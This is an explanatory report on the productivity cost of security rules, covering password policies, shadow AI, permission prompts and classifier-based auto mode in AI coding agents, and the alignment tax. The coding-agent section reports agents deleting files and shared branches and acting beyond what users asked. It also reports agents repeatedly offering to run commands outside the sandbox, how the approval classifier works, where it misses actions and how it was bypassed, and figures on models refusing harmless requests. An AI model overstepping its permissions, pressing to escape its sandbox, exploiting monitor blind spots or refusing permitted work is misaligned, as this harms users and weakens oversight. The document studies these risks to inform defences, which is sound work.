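*Detecting Shadow AI* quotes the survey's findings that 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies and 61% had avoided revealing that they had used it. Those who hid their AI use weren't necessarily breaking a rule, since they may just have worried about looking lazy. Jersey Finance's *Global Study* reports that only 40% of respondents said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. If the 44% and 40% figures come from the same group, some of the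 employees who admitted breaking policies must have had broader rules in mind, such as rules on confidential data.

Press reports from June 2026 give higher figures. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that 66% of office workers admitted secretly using banned AI tools. *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* (Hale, 2026) reports that two-thirds of workers used unapproved tools, and that workers were sharing sensitive business and customer information with public AI tools. These numbers don't show that rule-breaking has risen since the Melbourne survey, because the questions differed. For example, a tool that nobody has reviewed is unapproved, but using it may not break any rule.

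The surveys of workers also don't measure how much harm results. IBM's 2025 breach study, which *Detecting Shadow AI* also cites, reports that one organisation in five had suffered a breach due to shadow AI, and that organisations with a lot of shadow AI paid an average of $670,000 more per breach. However, IBM sells security services, and those organisations may have had weaker security in other ways.

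Top executives were nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to favour speed over AI security controls, according to Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026). Their preference is hard to explain by ignorance of the business, though they may not understand the security risks.

### Bans and approved alternatives

If people use shadow AI (AI tools their employer hasn't approved) because their employer offers nothing as useful, providing an approved tool should reduce it more than a ban would. Hale (2026) takes this view in *Shadow AI is actually the symptom* and blames failures of workplace policies, tools and training. The view is plausible, but there is little evidence for it.

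In early 2024, Nirschl and colleagues surveyed 224 European workers who used ChatGPT at work. Those whose employers had policies on generative AI used ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks and knew more about how it stores and processes data, although knowledge was low overall. The type of policy, such as restrictions or awareness measures, made no detectable difference to how people used ChatGPT. The survey left out anyone who had stopped using ChatGPT because of a ban, so it doesn't show that bans fail.

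In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, three participants responded to bans on AI by keeping it off their company devices but using it on their personal laptops. A ban could be harder on blind and low-vision workers than on their colleagues. One participant tried not to use AI, but could not keep everyone in a meeting waiting while pressing buttons to get back to a chat message. Another, who sometimes managed other employees, had "turned a blind eye" to AI use when it seemed to improve the work.

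This resembles Varian's weakest-link case. If the employee who finds a ban most burdensome moves company data to a personal laptop, the ban has made the data harder to protect. An exception for people who use AI to cope with a disability might therefore improve security as well as being fairer to them.

Giving employees an approved tool doesn't stop all of them from using others either. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. At least 12% must therefore have used both, which is more than a quarter of those who used their employer's tools. Some of them may have had permission to use the public tools too.

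Employees can also expose data through approved tools. The security company BlackFog commissioned a survey of 400 IT security decision-makers at British and American companies with more than 500 employees (Mitchell, 2026, *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data*). Among organisations that had had a data incident, 77% said an approved AI tool was involved. Employees may use approved tools more, and companies can more easily spot an incident in a tool they monitor, so this figure doesn't mean that approved tools are more dangerous.

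Banning chatbots could be an expensive way to protect data even if every employee obeyed. Suppose a chatbot saves an employee two hours a week, valued at $30 an hour, and an approved version costs the company $30 a month. Over a year with 48 working weeks, a ban would cost $2,880 per employee in lost time, while the approved tool would cost $360. The ban would be worthwhile only if it prevented at least $2,520 more in expected losses per employee each year than the approved tool did. That might be true for staff who handle patient records or unreleased source code, but probably not for most office workers.

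## Why organisations write rules that are too strict

The security team that writes a rule has little reason to notice if the rule costs the employer more than it saves. Executives blame the team if there is a breach, but nobody charges the team for the time other employees spend following the rule. That time shows up, if at all, as slightly slower work in every other department.

Suppose a company with 10,000 staff is considering an extra login step that takes each person 30 seconds a day. Over 220 working days, staff would spend about 18,300 hours on it, worth $917,000 at $50 an hour. The step would lower the yearly chance of a $20 million breach by 0.1 percentage points, saving an average of $20,000 a year. To pay for itself, it would have to lower the chance by 4.6 points. A manager who counts only the $20,000 will adopt the step, and the company will lose almost $900,000 a year.

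The manager may also gain from the step personally. If a breach would cost them a job they value at $200,000, the step is worth $200 a year to them and takes 1.8 hours of their time, or about $92 at the same rate. So even a manager who weighs costs and benefits carefully can choose a rule that is bad for the company.

### Password rules on sites that compete for users

If rules are too strict because the people who write them don't bear the burden, then rules should be more lenient wherever a difficult login loses the organisation money. In *Where Do Security Policies Come From?*, Florêncio and Herley (2010) looked for this pattern in the password rules of 75 American websites.

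They measured strictness by the weakest password a site would accept. If the shortest allowed password has N characters, and each comes from a set of C possible characters, its strength in bits is

N × log₂ C

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible passwords. Six digits give 19.9 bits, or a million possibilities. Eight characters drawn from uppercase letters, lowercase letters and digits give 47.6 bits, or about 218 trillion. The number of bits is a better measure of a rule's burden than of its safety, since the easily guessed "Pa$$w0rd" satisfies a 52-bit rule.

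None of the security reasons they examined explained which sites had strict password rules. Fidelity managed $1.4 trillion and accepted a six-digit PIN. PayPal, the site phishers targeted most in 2009, accepted eight digits. But USAJobs, a US government site for job applicants, required eight characters of four types. Neither a site's number of users nor its liability for losses predicted stricter rules. The median strength of the password rules was 19.9 bits for .com sites, 43.7 for universities and 47.6 for government sites.

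Rules were weaker on sites that carried advertising, bought search advertisements for their own names, or had users who could easily go elsewhere. Amazon, unlike a university, has a chance to sell something every time a user logs in. Florêncio and Herley concluded that most organisations have security staff who want stricter rules, but only some also have other staff with a strong enough reason to object.

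Mayer, Kirchner and Volkamer (2017), in *A Second Look at Password Composition Policies in the Wild*, checked 70 of these sites again in 2016 and added 67 German ones. The median strengths in bits were:

| | US sites, 2010 | US sites, 2016 | German sites, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users could choose another site | 19.9 | 26.6 | 26.2 |
| Users had no choice | 41.6 | 47.6 | 31.0 |
| Site carried advertising | 19.9 | 19.9 | 26.6 |
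| Site carried no advertising | 41.1 | 47.6 | 26.6 |
| Banks | 31.0 | 35.7 | 16.6 |
| Government sites | 47.6 | 52.7 | 47.6 |

Between 2010 and 2016, 37 of the American sites made their rules stricter and eight relaxed them. Sites whose users had a choice had weaker rules in both countries, but advertising made no difference in Germany. German banks had the weakest rules of all, although their customers had to cover only the first €150 of an unauthorised payment. One bank told the researchers that it didn't need strong passwords because it strictly limited login attempts and had secure data centres. German banks also required a second proof of identity for each transfer.

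These comparisons are mostly between businesses and either universities or government agencies, which differ from businesses in many ways besides competition. Florêncio and Herley acknowledged that official guidelines may have put more pressure on public bodies. Competition for users also can't explain why Princeton's rule required 52.7 bits in 2010 and MIT's only 31, since students at neither university could log in somewhere else.

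*Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale*, a larger study from 2023, found stricter rules on top-ranked sites than on lower-ranked ones, whereas the biggest sites in the 2010 sample had some of the weakest. It also found that 12% of sites accepted a single-character password, in many cases because of a default setting in the software they used. So plenty of sites are too lax, and sometimes nobody deliberately chose the rule.

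### Why rules are easier to add than to remove

Even a security team that wanted to remove useless rules would have trouble identifying them. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) pointed out that a break-in shows that a system was insecure, but years without one never show that it is secure, because the attack may still come. He had used a six-letter lower-case password at a major online retailer for 15 years without incident, but anyone who believes that longer passwords are necessary can reply that he has been lucky so far.

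Nobody can refute the claim that a precaution is necessary, because that would require showing that a system without it will never be breached. Organisations can therefore cite an attack to justify a new rule, but they can't cite a lack of attacks to justify removing an old one. The new rule may not even address the attack. Florêncio and Herley describe how a thief stole 32 million passwords that the website RockYou had stored in readable form. RockYou then raised its minimum password length from five characters to eight and required two types of character, though the thief had taken long passwords as easily as short ones.

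Such rules can become impossible to follow when combined. Using a different password for every account is enough to stop a leak at one site from exposing the others, but that doesn't make it necessary. For 100 accounts with random 40-bit passwords, a user would have to memorise 4,525 bits (4,000 for the passwords and 525 for which password belongs to which account), which is like memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi.

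Even the weaker claim that a precaution improves security is hard to test. If people who follow it fare no better than people who don't, its defenders can say that the attack it guards against hasn't happened yet. The attack may also be too rare for a study to detect the benefit. Suppose an extra login step takes 30 seconds, which a company can easily time, and cuts the company's yearly chance of a breach from 2% to 1.9%. A trial would need about 300,000 companies in each group, followed for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction.

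Herley thought that the resulting waste was worst for precautions that rely on human effort, because people have to repeat the effort every day. He proposed stating in advance when a precaution should make a difference and what result would count against it. The University of North Carolina researchers tested a claim of this kind when they measured how often a forced password change fails to keep out an attacker who has the old password. Testing a precise enough claim can therefore produce evidence against a rule, but the rule can take a long time to change. NIST didn't forbid forced changes outright until 2025, 15 years after that study.

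### What security managers say

Twenty years after Adams and Sasse defended users, *Security Managers Are Not the Enemy Either* (Reinfelder, Landwirth and Benenson, 2019) made a similar case for security managers. Managers' own accounts suggest that many have never considered how much time it takes to follow their rules, and that others have but can't do much about it.

For *Employees Who Don't Accept the Time Security Takes Are Not Aware Enough* (2023), Hielscher, Menges and colleagues held five workshops in Switzerland with 30 chief information security officers (CISOs), who run security at large organisations. They asked the CISOs how much time employees spent each day on tasks such as logging in. The answers ranged from zero to 15 minutes, and most of the CISOs admitted they had never thought about how much disruption logging in could cause. One said that an employee who didn't accept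 the time needed more awareness training. At an organisation with 15,300 employees, the average for the group, 15 minutes a day each is worth $42 million a year at $50 an hour.

The CISOs also had less power than their rules might suggest. They complained that attendance at security events was often voluntary and that they usually got money only after a major incident. Many valued fake phishing emails because the click rates gave them a number to show their superiors. One said that asking for time failed, but showing the phishing numbers worked. A board that sees how often employees click, but not how many hours they spend on security, will naturally conclude that employees need to do more.

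All 30 CISOs had come because they were interested in how people deal with security, so others may give the burden even less thought. More experienced managers seem to know about the problem. For *Lacking the Tools and Support to Fix Friction*, Hielscher, Schöps and colleagues interviewed 14 security managers and consultants with an average of 20 years' experience. The interviewees knew that security measures often reduced productivity and could make the organisation more vulnerable. They could identify the causes but could not fix them, because their organisations prioritised complying with external standards.

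There is little direct evidence that fear of blame makes rules stricter. Hielscher and colleagues cite earlier research in which CISOs were afraid of losing their jobs after an incident, but that doesn't show that they wrote stricter rules as a result. Banks have weaker password rules than universities, even though their security staff have at least as much to fear from a breach. One would expect the banks' rules to be among the strictest if blame were the main cause. It is also unclear whether a breach makes a site tighten its rules. Of the American sites that Mayer and colleagues checked, 13 of the 20 that had suffered a password breach since 2010 had tightened their rules, compared with 24 of the other 50. That difference could easily be due to chance, although with only 20 breached sites the study could also have missed a real effect. There is better evidence for the other half of the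 explanation, that rules are stricter where nobody in charge has to count the time they take.

### Auditors, insurers and standards

External standards can keep a rule in place after the security team has stopped believing in it. An auditor can quickly confirm that passwords expire every 90 days, but can't easily tell whether they are hard to guess. An insurer that uses a questionnaire to set its prices has the same reason to prefer rules that a customer can confirm by ticking a box. Following a standard also protects the manager, who can show after a breach that the company did what the standard required.

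Keeping a useless rule for this reason may be the right choice for the company. If 10,000 employees each spend eight minutes a year on forced password changes, that time is worth about $67,000. A customer with a $5 million contract might insist on a standard that still requires the changes. Dropping them would then be a mistake if it raised the chance of losing the contract by more than 1.3 percentage points, even if the changes prevented no attacks. Changing the standard would be better, because that would remove the same waste at every company that follows it.

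Standards don't fully determine companies' rules, though. *Please do not use !?_ or your License Plate Number* (2021) compared the password policies of German companies. Many matched the recommendations of the Federal Office for Information Security, the German government's security agency, and many still required several character types and regular changes. But no more than seven of the 64 policies had the same combination of minimum length, complexity and password age. Rules dictated by official advice would have been much more alike, so companies evidently had some freedom to make theirs easier.

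### When a strict rule makes sense

Managers have good reason to distrust averages of past losses, because rare breaches can be ruinous. Suppose 99 out of 100 breaches cost $1 million and the other one costs $2 billion. The true average is $21 million, but a manager who looks at 50 past breaches has a 61% chance of seeing no $2 billion breach. That manager would estimate the average at $1 million and greatly undervalue precautions.

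A company may also sensibly pay more than the expected loss to avoid a breach that would bankrupt it, as people do when they buy insurance. But this doesn't justify the extra login step, which costs 46 times what it saves on average and would break even only if the breach cost $917 million. Even if customers whose records leak lost ten times as much as the company did, the step would save the company and its customers $220,000 a year in total, less than a quarter of its cost.

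Managers can also defend applying the same rule to everyone. A uniform rule is easier to explain and enforce, and an attacker may be able to use an exempt employee's account to reach a more important one. In this example, though, exempting the 9,800 employees who cannot open the customer database would save the company about $898,000 a year, enough to pay several people to manage the exceptions. Requiring the extra step only of the 200 administrators who can open it would cost $18,300 a year, and would pay for itself if it kept at least 92% of the benefit.

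## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

Makers of AI coding agents face much the same choice as a security team adding a login step. They can ask users to approve every action, or only those risky enough to justify the interruption. Most have asked often, and many users now approve actions without reading the prompts or have turned the prompts off.

### What a coding agent does and why it asks

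A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on a computer. If a programmer asks it to fix a failing test, it reads the relevant files, edits one, runs the test, and tries again if the test still fails. A session can involve hundreds of such steps. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent works with the user's own privileges, so it can delete or send almost anything the user could.

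The riskiest tool is the shell, which runs any command the computer accepts. Blocking one deletion command achieves little, because there are many other ways to delete a file. In one accident that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory, because the shell interprets "~" as that directory. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which Anthropic published about its coding agent in March 2026, lists accidents among the company's own staff. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of code, and another tried to change the structure of a live database.

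Claude Code therefore asked for approval, by default, before it edited a file or ran a command. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) records that it also asked before reading files outside the folder it started in. Users who found this tiresome had three alternatives:

| Choice | Burden on the user | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | An interruption for every edit or command | The user stops reading |
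| Allow some actions in advance | Writing the rules | A broad rule lets almost anything through |
| Confine the agent to a sandbox | Setting it up and adjusting it for new tasks | The agent damages files inside the sandbox |
| Switch the prompts off | None, until an accident | Nothing stops a mistake |

A sandbox is a closed-off part of the computer that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. It needs little attention from users once it works, but Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes that blocked test suites and project builds. The agent then offered to run the failed command outside the sandbox, and after repeated offers some users turned the sandbox off.

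### How people use the prompts

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, puts the share at 97%. Anthropic does not explain in either account how it counted, so the rise may not reflect a change in behaviour. Users rejected a much larger share of plans (39%), in which the agent describes how it intends to do a whole task.

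Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had either bypassed them or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands in advance. Most of these rules were probably very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules, so the share of users with such a broad rule is between about a quarter and a half.

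Experienced users gave the agent more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The data covered only accounts opened since September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was using Claude Code about five times a day. These heavy users may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start.

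The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but they mostly didn't step in to prevent accidents. The most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%), and none of the five reasons listed in the study was danger.

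### Why a high approval rate proves little

A 97% approval rate sounds like negligence, but an attentive user would also approve nearly everything, because most commands are safe. Let d be the share of commands that are dangerous, c the share of those that the user catches, and f the share of harmless commands that the user rejects for other reasons. Then

approval rate = 1 − d·c − (1 − d)·f

If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who rejects every dangerous command and no others approves 99.9% of prompts, while a user who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. The approval rate is therefore a poor way to distinguish them. A lower rate doesn't show that users are careful, either. Users rejected 3% of prompts in Anthropic's data, but at the same odds, dangerous commands could account for at most 0.1 of those 3 percentage points. The rest would be disagreements about how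 to do the work.

As evidence, the high rejection rate for plans has the same weakness, since people may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach. It does show that Claude Code users don't approve everything. To find out whether they notice danger, researchers have to show them a dangerous command and record whether they approve it.

### A dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic commissioned such a test from a research company, which hired 1,053 professional testers. The testers knew only that it was a coding study, and they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier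 in its "auto mode", a language model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Ordinary users reject 3% of all prompts, and rejecting that many at random would catch 3% of the dangerous ones, only slightly fewer than the testers caught at the later stage. This looks like approval fatigue, the loss of attention from answering many requests, which resembles habituation to browser warnings. Part of the drop may instead occur because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

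As in the laboratory studies of browser warnings, the testers had less to lose than people doing their own work, so 13.6% may be too low for real projects. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the agent and gains if customers leave it working for hours. In its August announcement, it promotes newer models for this use and reports that auto mode users at companies completed about 25% more code changes. That comparison doesn't account for the possibility that keener programmers may have adopted auto mode first. But a bias would have to be very large to explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%.

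The table also shows that the testers would have added little to the classifier. A system that stopped a command if either the testers or the classifier flagged it would have caught 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

Herley's test gives a dollar cost for those six. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic. If a prompt appears every three minutes and takes five seconds to answer, a user spends about 27 hours a year on prompts, worth $1,333 at $50 an hour. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the prompts are worth that time only if the agent would otherwise do at least $9,800 of damage a year. If the classifier is already running, that threshold rises to $234,000. The prompt frequency and five-second response time are guesses, and the calculation leaves out the time the agent sits idle waiting for an answer. Spending 20 seconds to read each prompt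 properly would take 107 hours a year.

### What developers say, and what other users did

Independent research also suggests that many people approve prompts without much thought. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about prompts. Almost half of those 107 (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approved by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee thought a tool meant to save time defeated its purpose if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Even so, 76.6% of respondents said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 56.1% said they would never give an agent full control of the system.

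*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September about seven kinds of agent action, such as reading passwords or running destructive commands. It found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61% also did this. Programmers are used to checking code, but a command can leak a password without leaving a trace in it.

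Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the gap remained when the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Ignorance therefore doesn't seem to be the main problem, and more warnings about the danger seem unlikely to help much. However, the respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and it can be sensible to approve a routine command without close review.

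People from outside the software industry were much more attentive in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance.

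| How permission worked | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|
| The user decided on every action | 59.6% |
| A model let some actions through and sent the rest to the user | 53.9% |
| The user set rules in advance | 39.6% |

People who decided on every action blocked a share more than four times as large as Anthropic's testers did. But they made only 18 decisions, all in plain language, and more than a third of the requests should have been refused, whereas a programmer may see hundreds of harmless commands for each dangerous one. The actions also differed in seriousness, since some participants may have wanted the travel insurance.

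The poor result for rules set in advance is more surprising. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which put off most decisions until the action came up. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Yan counted 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, and participants had approved 133 of them.

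### Accidents

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports covered 13 products, including Claude Code (97 reports), OpenAI's Codex (61) and Cursor (37). Actual harm occurred in 158 of them, while the rest described attacks that researchers had demonstrated or weaknesses that nobody was known to have exploited. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, the loss was permanent in 40%.

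Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the reports. One Cursor user turned off the protection against deletion so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. These reports can't show how much riskier automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions used it without an accident. If a quarter of all sessions had no prompts, many accidents would probably happen in those sessions even if prompts prevented none.

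In another 31 reports, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything, and the prompt shows only its name. Reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't have helped these users unless they had also read the script.

### Automatic review becomes the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 for people who wanted to start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described it as safer than switching off the prompts, but not free of risk. On August 14 auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Large companies at first had to turn it on themselves. OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code have similar checkers.

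Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the project without any check, since programmers can usually reverse an edit. Most other actions go to the classifier, which works in two stages. The first makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second analyses that action at greater length. The classifier processes the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. This prevents the agent's arguments from leading it to a bad decision. When the classifier blocks something, the agent tries another way to do the task, and Claude Code resumes permission prompts only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

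A classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands, so its catch rate means little without its false alarms. Anthropic doesn't report any for that study. In March, Anthropic had tested an earlier version on other data:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by its staff) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
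| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

At a rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 500 harmless actions has about two of them blocked, and usually only has to try again. This burdens the user much less than 500 prompts would. The 17% figure is less certain because it comes from only 52 cases, in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted in trying to help. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic admitted that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

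The August account also compares real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the controlled test but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions.

Prompt injection is a separate problem, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file in the hope that an agent will obey them. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode succeeded. But with the permission checks bypassed, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. Automatic review made a clearer difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex,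 where it cut the attack success rate from 19% to 5.8%. The software blogger Willison wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that later in August a security researcher got past auto mode in most of a small number of trials.

### Permission the user never spelled out

Automatic review does much worse when an action is dangerous only because of something the user didn't mention. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to delete old experiment files, meaning only their own. The agent finds some that belong to a colleague and proposes to delete those too. The command doesn't look malicious, and the programmer never said to leave other people's files alone.

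Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three products on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks of this kind in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. The tasks came from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier stress test of auto mode. Yang and colleagues recorded the actions the agents attempted, then had each product's checker judge them again, with and without a sentence stating which files or jobs the agent was allowed to touch.

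| | Forbidden actions approved: original request | With the limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With the limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

With the original requests, the checkers could hardly tell forbidden actions from permitted ones. Claude Code's checker was also inconsistent, approving 13, then 10, then 16 of the same 24 forbidden actions over three rounds. A stronger model didn't solve the problem, because for 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the missing rule was not in the request or anything the agent had read.

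These figures don't contradict the 89% in Anthropic's study, where the commands were clearly dangerous. They show when a person has an advantage. The programmer knows whose files the request was about, and could stop the deletion if the prompt named the files' owner and the programmer read it. Asking about every command uses up the attention the programmer would need to read that prompt.

Users can state the limits at the start in one sentence instead of giving dozens of approvals. When Yang and colleagues had the agents repeat all the tasks with the limits included, none of the three products proposed a forbidden action. The researchers wrote those limits from the answer key, so this result is the best case. Real users may forget a limit, and Yan's participants mostly avoided committing themselves in advance. A plan may be a better place to ask, because users already read plans critically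 enough to reject 39% of them. The agent could list in the plan which files it will delete and who owns them.

Another approach is to let the agent act and make its actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions. On 11 tasks with a hidden destructive side effect, the agent noticed and undid the damage eight times, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. But reading a password can't be undone, so the system still prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

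## Measuring the alignment tax and how buyers respond to it

Permission prompts take up a user's time. Other safety measures make the AI model itself slower, more expensive or less useful. This alignment tax affects the companies that train models and the deployers who build products with them, as well as users.

### From Christiano to InstructGPT

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularised the term "alignment tax" and discussed ways of lowering the tax in a 2020 talk, *Current work in AI alignment*. The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Alignment tax* credits him with distinguishing between getting developers to bear the tax, through persuasion or an agreement among them, and lowering it by making AI methods easier to align. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, pointed out that a safe system can lose to an unsafe one by performing worse, costing more or arriving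 later.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues (2021) with the first study of the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) then made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by training the language model GPT-3 on people's preferences among its answers. According to Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, this training made the model worse at some standard tests of question answering and translation. Mixing some of the original training text back in reversed most of the decline.

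Leike's three taxes resemble Kokotajlo's categories:

| Tax | What it covers | Leike's account of InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Whatever the aligned model does worse | Losses on some standard tests |
| Development | Researchers, computing and pay for human raters | Roughly 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost |
| Time to deployment | The delay before release | Nine months at first, later about three |

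Leike suggested measuring the performance tax as the extra computing an aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If it always needs two attempts instead of one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of tasks, the tax is 30%. (Leike put this at 40%, which counts the first attempt as an extra one.)

### Reasoning ability lost to safety training

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the performance tax on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They trained s1.1-32B, a freely available model, on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful questions. One set, DirectRefusal, consisted of short refusals, while the other, SafeChain, included long chains of reasoning. They tested the model on competition mathematics, a broader set of mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions.

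| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Harmful questions answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe but erased all its gains from reasoning training. SafeChain reduced accuracy much less, but left the model answering almost a third of the harmful questions. The size of SafeChain's accuracy loss is uncertain because a third of the average comes from a competition test with only 30 problems, and the model solved three fewer of them after SafeChain.

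The tax also varied between models. After training on SafeChain, a model derived from DeepSeek-R1 scored only one percentage point lower on the science questions, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO32B, scored eight points lower and became no safer. Huang and colleagues suspected that the DeepSeek-derived model lost little because the SafeChain examples came from another DeepSeek model and so resembled its own reasoning.

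The safety training in these experiments was crude. It consisted entirely of harmful questions, without the ordinary material that had repaired most of InstructGPT's losses. Researchers have since tried gentler methods, such as freezing the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that such methods reduce the tax but leave a slight loss. A carefully trained model would therefore probably lose far less than 31 points.

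Some safety measures are meant to reduce a model's abilities. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released model solved 81% of tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%. K3.1 Pro still came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test, so the alignment tax may be close to zero for most customers. It falls on security professionals, who need hacking skills to test their own systems.

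### Refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal, when a model refuses a harmless request, also counts as a performance tax. Measurements differ more than a thousandfold, mainly because researchers test very different requests.

*RefusalBench* (2026) used prompts about biological research. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen biological sequences for hazards. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) pooled prompts from public refusal tests. Test designers wrote many of those prompts to sound suspicious. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports on a month of real traffic.

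| Model | Harmless requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 biology prompts, five tries each | 91.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The same 12 prompts | 41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Screening harmless sequences | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Screening harmless sequences | 6.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 (input filter only) | 5,914 prompts from refusal tests | 8.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (safety classifiers) | Real traffic | 0.05% |

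If an office worker sends 50 harmless requests on each of 220 working days, 0.05% of them are refused, and each refusal wastes two minutes, the worker loses about 11 minutes a year. A biologist who sends 20 requests a day and has 37.6% of them refused loses 55 hours, a difference that can't be seen in an average over all customers.

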